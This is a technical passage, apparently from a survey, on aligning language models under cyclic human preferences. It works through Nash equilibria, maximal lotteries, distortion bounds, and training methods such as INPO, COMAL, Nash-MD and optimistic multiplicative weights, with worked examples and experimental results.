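Liu and colleagues compared several training methods on the A, B, C matrix, starting each from 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. In every round, they drew new comparisons from the current policy and started the update from that policy. They set β to 0.3 and used enough samples to keep sampling error small.

Iterative IPO spiraled away from the equilibrium, as the theory predicts, because exact IPO updates with α = 1 and λ = 1 are multiplicative weights updates. The motion is slow because β is so small. Near the equilibrium, a lap takes about 100 rounds, and the distance from the equilibrium grows by only about 0.2% per round. The run lasted 5,000 rounds, long enough for the spiral to become obvious.

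Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) produced almost the same path. It estimates each response's win rate against the current policy and trains the model so that

log[π_new(i) / π(i)] = β[u(i) − 1/2].

Multiplicative weights would subtract log Z instead of β/2. The previous section showed that log Z is always at least β/2, but the difference is tiny for small updates. At the starting policy with β = 0.3, the difference is about 0.0004, so subtracting β/2 has almost no effect on the circling.

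Within 100 rounds, iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave one output almost all the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round converges to a nearly deterministic policy, and the next round jumps to the output that beats it because new comparisons favour that output. A round would converge this way if its labels were close to unanimous, because the fitted scores would then grow very large.

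With exact preference probabilities, however, the first jump should not happen so quickly. Solving the DPO loss for the starting policy with β = 0.3 moves it only to about 17% A, 47% B and 36% C. The outward spiral could also explain the later extremes. Since a DPO update acts like an IPO update four times as large, the policy's distance from the equilibrium grows about 16 times as fast under DPO, and the policy could get close to the boundary within a few dozen rounds. Near the boundary, it produces one output almost exclusively for several rounds before switching to the next. Under both explanations the policy ends up alternating between extremes, but only the first requires each round to turn a moderate policy into an extreme one.

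A fourth method, iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), converged. It keeps part of the KL penalty tied to a fixed reference, and its exact update matches Chen and colleagues' formula with λ = 1 and α = 1 − βτ. Here β was 0.3 and τ was 0.1, so α was 0.97. This small pull towards the fixed reference was enough to overcome the slow outward drift at that β. The final policy was the equilibrium of the penalised game but could still be beaten in the original game. COMAL, which moves INPO's reference from time to time, reached the original game's equilibrium.

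### What real training runs have shown

In a real language model, repeated preference training first brings large gains. Liu and colleagues trained three models on prompts from UltraFeedback, split into six subsets, one for each round. The table shows results for the best checkpoint of each run, judged by the model that supplied the training preferences. The last column compares these checkpoints with a model trained by a single pass of DPO over all the prompts.

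| Starting model | Method | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against single-pass DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Iterative IPO | 94% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | INPO | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Iterative IPO | 92% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INPO | 91% | 76% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Iterative IPO | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | INPO, smaller penalty | 74% | 66% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | INPO, larger penalty | 77% | 70% |

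At least some of the improvement carries over to a different judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, iterative IPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 21.3 to 43.8. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 77.0 to 71.5.

Some of the runs later went wrong. With a weak KL penalty, both iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at round 7. This looks like the instability in the theory, but a preference cycle cannot have caused it, because of how the researchers built the judge. They averaged the preference probabilities of two Bradley–Terry reward models, r₁ and r₂. The average is above one half exactly when

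r₁(i) + r₂(i) > r₁(j) + r₂(j),

so the sum of the two scores ranks all the responses. A single Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce all of this judge's probabilities, but the judge's preferences are transitive.

Other causes are more likely. The first six rounds use up the whole set of prompts, so round 7 is the first to reuse them, and the model may have overfitted. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fragile because it had already gone through extensive post-training. Qwen2.5-7B stayed stable for all 18 rounds with the same weak penalty. Making the penalty 50 times as strong stabilised the Llama runs but slowed improvement. With the strong penalty, iterative IPO needed 18 rounds to become about as good as it had been after six with the weak one.

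The runs on Qwen2-1.5B are a better test for cycles. They lasted up to 42 rounds, or seven passes over the prompts, and used a judge that reads two responses together and picks the better one. Such a judge's preferences can be cyclic, unlike a ranking by the sum of two scores. Liu and colleagues had it compare every pair among the five responses to each prompt before choosing the best and worst.

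Iterative IPO improved quickly during the first pass, then fell behind the other methods while its responses became much longer. Its win rates against the starting model and the two single-pass models did not change between its best and last checkpoints, so it seems to have stopped improving rather than become worse. INPO kept improving for longer, but its win rate began to fall after the fifth pass. Between its best and last checkpoints, its win rate against the starting model fell from 77% to 70% with the larger penalty and from 74% to 69% with the smaller one.

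These results do not demonstrate a cycle. A falling win rate could mean that the policy is cycling, but overfitting would also lower it, and Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had begun to converge or overfit. Training against a judge that favours length could make responses longer even if the judge's preferences are transitive. A decline over the last two passes, without a later recovery, covers too little of a possible cycle to tell these explanations apart.

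The thresholds from the theory also can't settle the question. The weak KL penalty corresponds to β = 500. An exact update with this β would multiply the relative odds of two responses by e⁵, or about 150, for every percentage point of difference in their win rates. It would make both iterative IPO and INPO unstable on almost any cycle at the top. But three passes over about 10,000 pairs at a very low learning rate presumably stop far short of the exact solution, so the effective update is much weaker, and the penalty alone does not determine its size.

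The published curves could also miss cycling because they show each checkpoint's win rate against a fixed group of models, averaged over many prompts. If the best response to one prompt is moving from A to B while another prompt's is moving from B to C, the changes can cancel out in the average. The policy could circle on every prompt while the overall win rate stays flat. Comparisons between finished models are averaged in the same way. The four Qwen2-1.5B models from iterative IPO, the two versions of INPO, and COMAL can be ranked so that each beats all those below it, both at their best and at their last checkpoints, but individual prompts could still have cycles.

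A more direct test would be to save responses to the same prompts from every checkpoint and have the training judge compare them all in pairs. Under exact multiplicative weights, each new policy wins at least half the time against the one just before it, because the update shifts probability towards outputs that beat the old policy. A circling policy should therefore keep beating its immediate predecessor but eventually lose to a much older checkpoint, and kinds of response that had become rare should return. If a checkpoint loses to the one just before it, the cause is something other than ideal circling, such as overfitting or a failed update. The judge would have to see each pair in both orders to limit position bias.

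## The mixed equilibrium as a training target

A policy training on a cycle needs somewhere to settle. The usual proposal is the Nash equilibrium of the preference game.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

A policy at equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, even one designed to beat it, because the game is symmetric. Let v be the highest win rate a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a policy that holds the first player to v, which guarantees the opponent 1 − v. Both players choose from the same policies and face the same judges, so they can guarantee the same win rate. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v is one half.

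Because the preference game is symmetric, a policy that is optimal for one side is also optimal for the other, so only one policy needs training. In most two-player games the two sides need different strategies, and the standard approach is to train two models against each other, which takes more memory and is often unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single policy can approach the equilibrium by playing against itself, with each output's reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, since the last policy may still be cycling. The next section covers methods that make the last policy converge.

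The 50% guarantee is an average over judges. If 51% of people always prefer the policy's output to a rival's and 49% never do, the policy meets the guarantee.

### Solving the A, B, C game

When an equilibrium uses all three outputs, each of them must tie with the mixture. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of A, B and C. B beats A by a margin of 0.4 above one half, C beats B by 0.4, and A beats C by 0.3, so the three ties require

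- for A: 0.3c − 0.4b = 0
- for B: 0.4a − 0.4c = 0
- for C: 0.4b − 0.3a = 0

The second equation gives a = c and the first gives b = ¾c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

In any cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beat C 90% of the time instead of 80%, all three margins would be 0.4 and each output would get one third. A's better record would therefore lower its own share from 36% to 33% and raise B's from 27% to 33%. This happens because C would lose more heavily to A, and could only tie with the mixture if the mixture contained less A and more B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* counts this kind of behaviour against the equilibrium because it violates monotonicity, the requirement that an output should never become less likely because some people rank it higher.

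### The maximal lottery

Social choice theorists studied this solution long before anyone trained a language model. They call a probability distribution over options a lottery. A maximal lottery does at least as well as any other lottery when we draw an option from each and ask a random person to choose. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras, who published the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, who developed it systematically in 1984. Later researchers rediscovered it under other names, including the von Neumann winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the target of Nash learning from human feedback is a maximal lottery. The result still holds if some people are indifferent between two outputs, as long as they choose at random.

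Part of the mixed equilibrium's appeal comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no deterministic voting rule can respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and compare two options without regard to how people rank the others. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that if the rule can choose lotteries, then under certain assumptions about how people compare them, exactly one rule satisfies versions of these requirements, and it selects the maximal lottery.

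If the same lottery is maximal for each of two populations, it stays maximal when developers combine the two populations' datasets, because no other lottery beats it in either one.

### When one output takes all the probability

The equilibrium need not be a mixture. As the first section reported, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, an equilibrium on a single output exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. If always giving output x is an equilibrium, no other output beats x, so without ties x beats them all and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner never loses, so always giving it is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is unique because the winner ties only with itself, so always giving it beats any policy that sometimes gives another output.

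Without ties, a mixed equilibrium always uses at least three outputs. If it used only two, one would beat the other and so win more than half the time against the mixture.

The four-response example from the first section shows how abruptly the target can change. Without the fourth response, the equilibrium gives the three responses in the cycle probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Adding the fourth response, which narrowly beats each of them, moves all the probability to that response, even though it wins only 52% of comparisons against the earlier mixture.

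Even a response in the top cycle can have zero probability in the equilibrium (see the section on circling). In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, four responses form a cycle, and every comparison has a two-thirds majority. The only equilibrium gives three responses a probability of one third each and the fourth zero, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of those three.

### Maximal lotteries in a language model

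*Jackpot!* compared the two targets on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The model was asked for its favourite colour and trained on 2,048 synthetic comparisons, each made by drawing two colours and one member of an invented population. One copy learned from a Bradley–Terry reward model with no KL penalty. Another used the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, with preference probabilities taken directly from the dataset.

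| Population | Reward model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same five people, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle | Always green | About 33% each |

The first population is the colour example from the section on scores, where blue is the Condorcet winner but red has the highest Borda score. Removing green, which is nobody's favourite, switches the reward-trained model from red to blue. The self-play model gives blue with or without green. In the cyclic population all three Borda scores are equal, so green was favoured by chance.

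The first two rows are good evidence that the difference between the rules carries over to a real model, but the third is weaker. To help the self-play model explore, the researchers rewarded it for varied outputs and filled 10% of each batch with colours drawn uniformly. Both measures push the policy towards equal shares, which is also the equilibrium of this cycle. A cycle with uneven margins would have been a better test. Choosing among three one-word answers is also far easier than finding an equilibrium over the long responses of a deployed model.

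### How much welfare the equilibrium can lose

A policy that wins comparisons may still fail to give people what they value, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss, assuming each person assigns every output a utility between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. If the distortion is 2, people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

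In this model, someone who values x at u and y at v chooses x with probability σ(κ(u − v)), where κ is the sharpness of the judges (higher means less random). Some randomness is useful because people then choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose three of five people value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. The average utility is 0.94 for red and 0.60 for blue. With κ = 10, the first three choose blue 73% of the time, so blue wins only 44% of comparisons overall and the equilibrium puts all its probability on red. With κ = 50, they choose blue 99% of the time, so blue wins 60% overall and the equilibrium puts all its probability on blue.

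The equilibrium's distortion is at most

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is close to κ/2 for sharp judges. To prove this, let s = σ(κ) − 1/2. The curve σ(κd) − 1/2 bends downwards as d goes from 0 to 1, so it lies below its tangent at zero, (κ/4)d, and above the straight line sd. These two bounds imply that, for any utilities u and v,

σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (κ/4)u − sv.

If u is at least v, the tangent gives the inequality, since s is at most κ/4. If u is less than v, the line gives it. We then compare the equilibrium policy with the policy that has the highest average utility, and average the inequality over people and outputs. The left-hand side becomes the equilibrium policy's win rate minus one half, which cannot be negative. The right-hand side becomes κ/4 times the equilibrium policy's average utility, minus s times the best policy's. The best average utility is therefore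 at most κ/(4s) times the equilibrium policy's, and substituting for s gives the formula.

Without a KL penalty, reward training selects the Borda winner. For that winner, Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, so their upper bound is the square of this one.

| Sharpness κ | Equilibrium's distortion | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
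| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The Borda winner's true worst case may be smaller than its bound, but for sharp judges it is at least about κ, twice the equilibrium's. The gap can be much wider when the policy has to stay within a set KL distance of a reference policy. The equilibrium keeps its bound relative to the best policy within that distance, while the distortion of reward training can grow exponentially with κ. In the paper's example, most comparisons involve an output that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted scores mainly reflect how the other two outputs do against that one, so they can put those two in the wrong order, and the policy has to choose between them.

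No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less distortion than the equilibrium when there are many outputs. Suppose κ = 10 and 4.8% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other output 52.5% of the time, so A ties with every other output. Those outputs also tie with each other. The data look the same as if everyone were indifferent, so they can't be used to identify A, even though its average utility is five times as high as any other output's.

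The equilibrium therefore has the best possible worst case, but the guarantee is weak when judges are sharp. With κ = 10, it guarantees only a fifth of the achievable average. The worst case occurs when a small minority has a strong preference, which is a reason to doubt that the equilibrium protects such groups.

### Does the mixture protect minority views?

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that a policy trained toward a mixed equilibrium keeps producing several responses, whereas reward training without a penalty would leave it with one.

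*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives a counterexample. Suppose there are two outputs, and 51% of people prefer the first. The first is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always produces it, as reward training would, and the other 49% never get the output they prefer. If opinion shifts to 49–51, the policy switches completely to the second output.

When there is a cycle, several outputs do get a share, but the shares don't match the number of people who favour each output. One example is the population from the section on where cycles come from, in which 40% rank the outputs C, B, A, 35% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them A, C, B.

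| Output | First choice of | Equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 30% |
| B | 35% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 50% |

More people rank B first than A, but B gets a smaller share. With these three groups, an output's share is 1 minus twice the fraction of people who rank it second. For example, C's share depends on the margin between A and B, and only the A, C, B group prefers A to B. If a quarter of the people who rank C first joined the B, A, C group, C's supporters would fall from 40% to 30% of the population, but C would keep its 50% share.

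*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth function of the preference probability, used as the game's payoff, makes the policy match people's preferences exactly. For example, suppose people prefer one of two outputs 51% of the time. With any payoff that increases with the preference probability, that output earns more than the other whichever output the opponent plays, so the equilibrium policy still always produces it.

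One could instead pick a person at random and give their favourite output, which would produce 51% and 49%. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that a preference matrix doesn't contain enough information to apply it. Suppose half of a population ranks three outputs A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and nobody's favourite is B. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but nobody's favourite is A. Even unlimited pairwise data could not distinguish these populations unless it recorded which answers came from the same person.

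The equilibrium mixes when majority preferences conflict with each other, and a large minority is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Mixing avoids picking an arbitrary winner from a cycle, but I would not call it preserving minority views.

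## Training methods that reach a mixed equilibrium

Under multiplicative weights, the policy circles a mixed equilibrium without settling on it, but the average of the policies during training comes close. A developer can use that average or change the update so that the last policy converges. Changing the update suits language models better because developers normally deploy a single trained model.

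### Averaging past policies

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the method of Swamy and colleagues from the previous section, relies on the average policy. (SPO is separate from the similarly named SPPO in the section on repeated training.) SPO can use any learning rule whose regret per round falls to zero, and the exploitability of the average policy then falls to zero too.

For multiplicative weights, we can choose the best fixed β in the bound from the section on circling. After T updates, the average policy's exploitability is then at most

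√(log(1/p) / (2T)),

where p is the smallest starting probability. With three outputs and a uniform start, it takes about 5,500 updates to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01.

The solution is the average of all 5,500 policies. To sample from it, a developer has to pick one policy at random for each response, so every checkpoint must stay available. With large language models this takes too many resources to be practical, and Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had done it. Averaging the networks' parameters takes far fewer resources, but the resulting network does not generally produce the averaged probabilities.

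The practical version of SPO therefore returns the single policy from the run that does best on validation data, and the theorem does not cover that policy. In an experiment with a simulated walking robot, Swamy and colleagues compared trajectories by where the robot finished. Each finishing direction lost to the directions just ahead of it around a circle, and finishing further from the centre was better. The equilibrium spreads the finishing points evenly around the circle. During training the robot's finishing point kept sweeping around the circle, so the training run as a whole matched the equilibrium, but an opponent could beat any single checkpoint by finishing slightly further round.

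### Adding a KL penalty to the game

Munos and colleagues change the game so that the last policy can settle. Each player pays for moving away from a reference policy, and the first player's payoff becomes

(win rate of π over π′) − 1/2 − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

If the opponent is fixed, finding the best reply is the same problem as KL-penalised reward training, with the win rate as the score and 1/τ in place of β. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself, so

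π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp(u(i)/τ), where u(i) = Σ_j P(i, j) π(j).

Exactly one policy satisfies this equation, and it is usually not the equilibrium of the original game. In the A, B, C example, every output has a payoff of one half against the equilibrium mixture of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, so the exponential factors are all equal and the right-hand side reduces to π_ref. The original equilibrium therefore solves the new equation only if it equals the reference policy.

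With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, solving the equation numerically gives about 34% A, 28% B and 38% C. The payoffs of A, B and C against this policy are 0.500, 0.483 and 0.512. C's payoff is 0.029 higher than B's, so the policy gives C about e^(0.029/0.1) ≈ 1.34 times as often as B. An opponent that always gives C beats this policy 51.2% of the time.

| Reference (A, B, C) | τ | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
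|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 32% | 33% | 35% | 53.5% |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 34% | 28% | 38% | 51.2% |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 36% | 27% | 37% | 50.1% |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.1 | 27% | 28% | 45% | 52.9% |
| No penalty | 0 | 36% | 27% | 36% | 50.0% |

In the fourth row, the reference favours B, but B's share hardly rises above its original equilibrium value. C gains instead, because C beats B. A penalty towards a reference model can therefore raise the share of an output that the model does not favour.

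We can also work out how exploitable the penalised equilibrium is. Taking logarithms of the equation gives u(i) = τ log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) plus a constant, and the average of u(i) under π is one half. The exploitability is therefore

τ [max_i log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

It is small when τ is small, unless the policy has had to raise some output far above its reference probability.

#### Nash-MD and INPO

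Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, first mixes the current policy with the reference,

π_mix(i) ∝ π(i)^(1−βτ) π_ref(i)^(βτ),

and then takes a multiplicative weights step from the mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent:

π_new(i) ∝ π_mix(i) exp(β Σ_j P(i, j) π_mix(j)).

If π_τ is the penalised equilibrium, one update satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_new) ≤ (1 − βτ) KL(π_τ ‖ π) + 2β².

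In each update, the pull towards the reference shrinks the distance by a fraction βτ, and the finite step size β adds at most 2β². With a fixed β, the bound never falls below 2β/τ, so the theorem uses step sizes that shrink as 2/(τ(t + 2)). The distance after T updates is then at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, though actual progress may be much faster.

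Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference, not the whole history, but sampling from their mixture is still slow. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left it out of the language-model experiments in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for this reason. They estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours.

INPO also starts its step from π_mix, but measures win rates against the current policy, so it can sample from that policy alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, also avoid estimating a win rate for each response. They sample pairs from the current policy π, ask the judge for a winner w and a loser l, and choose π_new to minimise the average of

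[log(π_new(w)/π_new(l)) − log(π_mix(w)/π_mix(l)) − β/2]².

A single verdict shows only which response won, but each response is compared with many others drawn from π, and the least-squares fit averages over these comparisons. The best fit therefore changes the log-odds of two responses by β times the difference between their average win rates, which is the update we want.

INPO returns its last policy, but Zhang and colleagues proved convergence only for the average of its policies. Liu and colleagues later proved that the last policy also converges when updates are exact. If β is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each step reduces the bound on the KL distance from the penalised equilibrium by at least a fraction βτ/2. With τ = 0.1, β can be about 0.2, and reducing the bound tenfold takes about 230 steps. With τ = 0.01, β can be only about 0.02, and the same reduction takes about 23,000 steps, a hundred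 times as many. In the A, B, C example, the smaller τ lowers exploitability from 0.012 to 0.001.

#### Results on language models

Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare their summaries. The best version of Nash-MD gave the reference a weight of 0.125 in the mixture. It beat all 13 other models, including plain self-play (59% of comparisons) and RLHF (60%). A model trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but lost to Nash-MD 84% of the time, because it had learned to beat one opponent rather than to write summaries that do well against many. Versions that used averaged parameters lost to the best Nash-MD model in 55% to 73% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not tune each method separately and that the RLHF model learned from a different kind of judge.

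Zhang and colleagues compared three rounds of INPO to iterative DPO, starting from the same version of Llama-3-8B. With a pairwise preference model as the judge, INPO scored 41.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and iterative DPO scored 28.5%. With a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge, the scores were 37.5% and 28.3%. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences, so cycles cannot explain INPO's nine-point lead, at least in that comparison.

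*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) adapts INPO to text-to-image models. It replaces the squared loss with a logistic one, so the exact derivation above no longer applies.

### Resetting the reference

A smaller τ gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to reach it. COMAL, from Liu and colleagues, avoids this trade-off by solving a penalised game with a convenient τ, making the solution the new reference, and solving the game again.

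Each solved game brings the policy closer to the original equilibrium. Let π be the current reference, π_new the penalised equilibrium, and u_new(i) the win rate of output i against π_new. Then

log π_new(i) − log π(i) = u_new(i)/τ − log Z.

If we average both sides with weights π_new, the left-hand side becomes KL(π_new ‖ π) and the right-hand side becomes 1/(2τ) − log Z, because every policy ties with itself. Now we average with weights π*, an equilibrium of the original game that uses every output. The right-hand side is the same as before, since π* ties with π_new. The left-hand side is the reduction in the distance from π*. Therefore

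KL(π* ‖ π_new) = KL(π* ‖ π) − KL(π_new ‖ π).

For any positive τ, the policy gets closer to equilibrium by exactly the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The table shows this for the A, B, C example with τ = 0.1, assuming we solve each game exactly.

| Games solved | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 0.122 | 64.0% |
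| 1 | 27.5% | 28.0% | 44.5% | 0.021 | 52.9% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 23.9% | 40.2% | 0.004 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 38.0% | 25.8% | 36.2% | 0.001 | 50.7% |

The policy still circles the equilibrium, but now it spirals inward. The last column falls less steadily than the distance because the best opponent changes from C to A to B along the way.

#### Why a moving reference can help or harm

In the section on repeated training, a reference that followed the policy at every step made training unstable. COMAL also moves the reference to the current policy, yet it converges. The two updates look almost the same:

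- following at every step: π_new(i) ∝ π(i) exp(β u_old(i))
- resetting after solving the game: π_new(i) ∝ π(i) exp(u_new(i)/τ)

Here u_old(i) is the win rate of output i against the old policy. The first update therefore moves towards outputs that beat the old policy, and it overshoots because it doesn't account for how this move changes the payoffs. The second update uses payoffs that are consistent with the policy it produces.

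When each output in a symmetric cycle beats the next 80% of the time and the policy is close to uniform, following with β = 10 doubles the policy's deviation from uniform at each step. Solving the game with τ = 0.1, which makes 1/τ equal to 10 as well, halves the deviation at each step.

The inner loop finds the consistent payoffs, and it needs a fixed reference to do so. If a developer reset the reference after every inner step, the policy would start each step at its reference, where the penalty and its gradient are zero. The penalty would therefore have no effect, and the method would reduce to multiplicative weights.

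#### COMAL on a language model

For Qwen2-1.5B, Liu and colleagues used INPO as COMAL's inner solver. They could not tell exactly when INPO had solved the game, so they reset the reference at the start of the third pass over the prompts, when progress stalled. COMAL then kept improving until the sixth pass. The table compares its best checkpoint with those of the other methods.

| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
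|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% |
| Single-pass DPO | 70.6% |
| Single-pass IPO | 68.8% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% |
| INPO, larger penalty | 55.2% |
| INPO, smaller penalty | 51.3% |

COMAL wins more than half the time against every opponent, as an equilibrium policy would. But the test set has only 805 prompts, so the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points and the 51.3% win rate is compatible with a tie. The same judge also supplied the training preferences. And a policy that beats six opponents may still lose to one trained to beat it.

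The experiment also does not isolate the effect of resetting. When Liu and colleagues reset the reference, they also cut β to a fifth of its previous value to stabilize training. Neither INPO run made that change partway through, so some of COMAL's advantage may come from the smaller updates.

#### Magnetic Preference Optimization

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reset the reference after a fixed number of steps, so they don't have to judge when the inner game is solved. They call the reference a magnet because it attracts the policy. They prove that the solutions of successive penalised games converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they don't assume that this equilibrium gives every output positive probability.

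Their implementation differs from the theorem in an important way. To save memory, it uses one frozen copy of the model as both the reference and the opponent, and replaces that copy at each reset. The policy then learns to beat the old policy rather than to be a best reply to itself. An exact solution of this inner problem would be

π_new(i) ∝ π(i) exp(u_old(i)/τ),

which is a multiplicative weights step with β = 1/τ. On a cycle, exact solutions would therefore spiral outward. Stopping the inner loop early makes the step smaller, but it does not supply the consistent payoffs that the theorem relies on.

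The language-model results are still good. After three rounds of safety training on Gemma-2B, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 79.5% of the time and the starting model's 9.6%, and the rest were ties. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1% of the time and tied 54.2%. A run with a fixed reference also did worse than one with resets. But a fixed reference limits how far a model can move from its starting point, so it would slow improvement even if the judge's preferences had no cycles. On Llama-3-8B, four rounds raised the average score on a set of general benchmarks only from 33.2 to 34.0.

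#### Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues replace sudden resets with gradual ones. Their method, Nash Prox, penalises distance from both the fixed reference and a target policy. At each step, the target's parameters move a fraction κ of the way towards the current policy's parameters. The target takes roughly 1/κ steps to catch up, so it acts like a reference that the developer resets about that often. It lags far enough behind the current policy to stabilise training.

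Because the reference is fixed, Nash Prox is designed to reach the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than the original one. The second penalty makes that equilibrium easier to reach but does not change it, because the penalty vanishes once the target matches the policy.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B and evaluated it with a separate, larger model, Gemma3-27B-IT. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO. The 99.9% confidence intervals extend about 1.7 points either way, so these leads are small but clear. Because the evaluator was a separate model, the leads do not depend on the training judge.

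### Looking one step ahead

The updates that converge use payoffs against the new policy, which aren't known until after the update. A training method can find these payoffs by solving an inner game, or estimate them with less computation.

An extragradient method takes a trial step and measures the payoffs there. It then returns to the starting policy and uses those payoffs for the real step:

π_trial(i) ∝ π(i) exp(β Σ_j P(i, j) π(j))

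π_new(i) ∝ π(i) exp(β Σ_j P(i, j) π_trial(j)).

This takes two sets of comparisons per update. Optimistic multiplicative weights needs only one, because it predicts the next payoffs from the last two. If output i's payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.53, the method predicts 0.56. In general the prediction is 2u_t(i) − u_{t−1}(i), which gives

π_new(i) ∝ π(i) exp(β [2u_t(i) − u_{t−1}(i)]).

On the same symmetric cycle with β = 1, each multiplicative weights step rotates a near-uniform policy's deviation from uniform by about 10 degrees and increases it by 1.5%. An extragradient step rotates the deviation by about the same angle but reduces it by 1.5%. If the steps are too large, the trial policy poorly approximates the new one. With β = 10, for example, an extragradient step makes the deviation about 2.6 times as large.

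#### Linear convergence without a penalty

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges to an equilibrium of the original preference game. Any β below 1 is small enough for this result, whatever the preference matrix. The policy may oscillate at first, but after this initial period a bound on its KL distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step (linear convergence). The number of steps needed after the initial period to reach an exploitability of δ therefore grows only as log(1/δ), compared with 1/δ² for averaging and 1/δ for the extragradient method EGPO.

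An earlier result by Wei and colleagues, from 2020, required a unique equilibrium, and the waiting time could grow exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability, ε, approached zero. Chen and colleagues allow many equilibria and reduce this growth to a power of 1/ε. To handle outputs that have become extremely rare, they show that the probabilities of these outputs can grow exponentially once they become good replies.

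The guaranteed rate can still be very slow because it is proportional to ε³. With 1,000 outputs, ε is at most 0.001, so ε³ is at most one billionth. Chen and colleagues do not think their bounds are tight. They also cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that no single rate covers all games, because the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two actions.

The theorem also requires an equilibrium that gives every output positive probability. This rules out any game with a Condorcet winner, and any game with an output so bad that no equilibrium uses it. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to nonsensical responses, so the condition will almost never hold for the full set of possible responses. COMAL's convergence theorem makes the same assumption, but the argument above needs it only to get an exact equality. Without it, π* still wins at least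 half the time against π_new, so the distance falls by at least KL(π_new ‖ π).

In simulations with 10 outputs, each with its own adjustable probability, the exploitability of optimistic multiplicative weights fell at a steady exponential rate. The method also did better than the others when a neural network represented a policy over 100 outputs. Three methods that solve an inner problem at each step, including Magnetic Preference Optimization, failed to converge with ten inner steps, even though they took 3 to 10 times as long to run. However, most of the test matrices met the theorem's requirement that an equilibrium use every output.

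Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test the method on a language model. Their neural version also samples pairs uniformly from all outputs, which is easy with 100 outputs but not with sentences. Tiapkin and colleagues raise the same objection to EGPO. In their own small game, where a neural network had to handle many contexts, EGPO's trial steps were not enough to stabilise training.

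### From the theorems to language models

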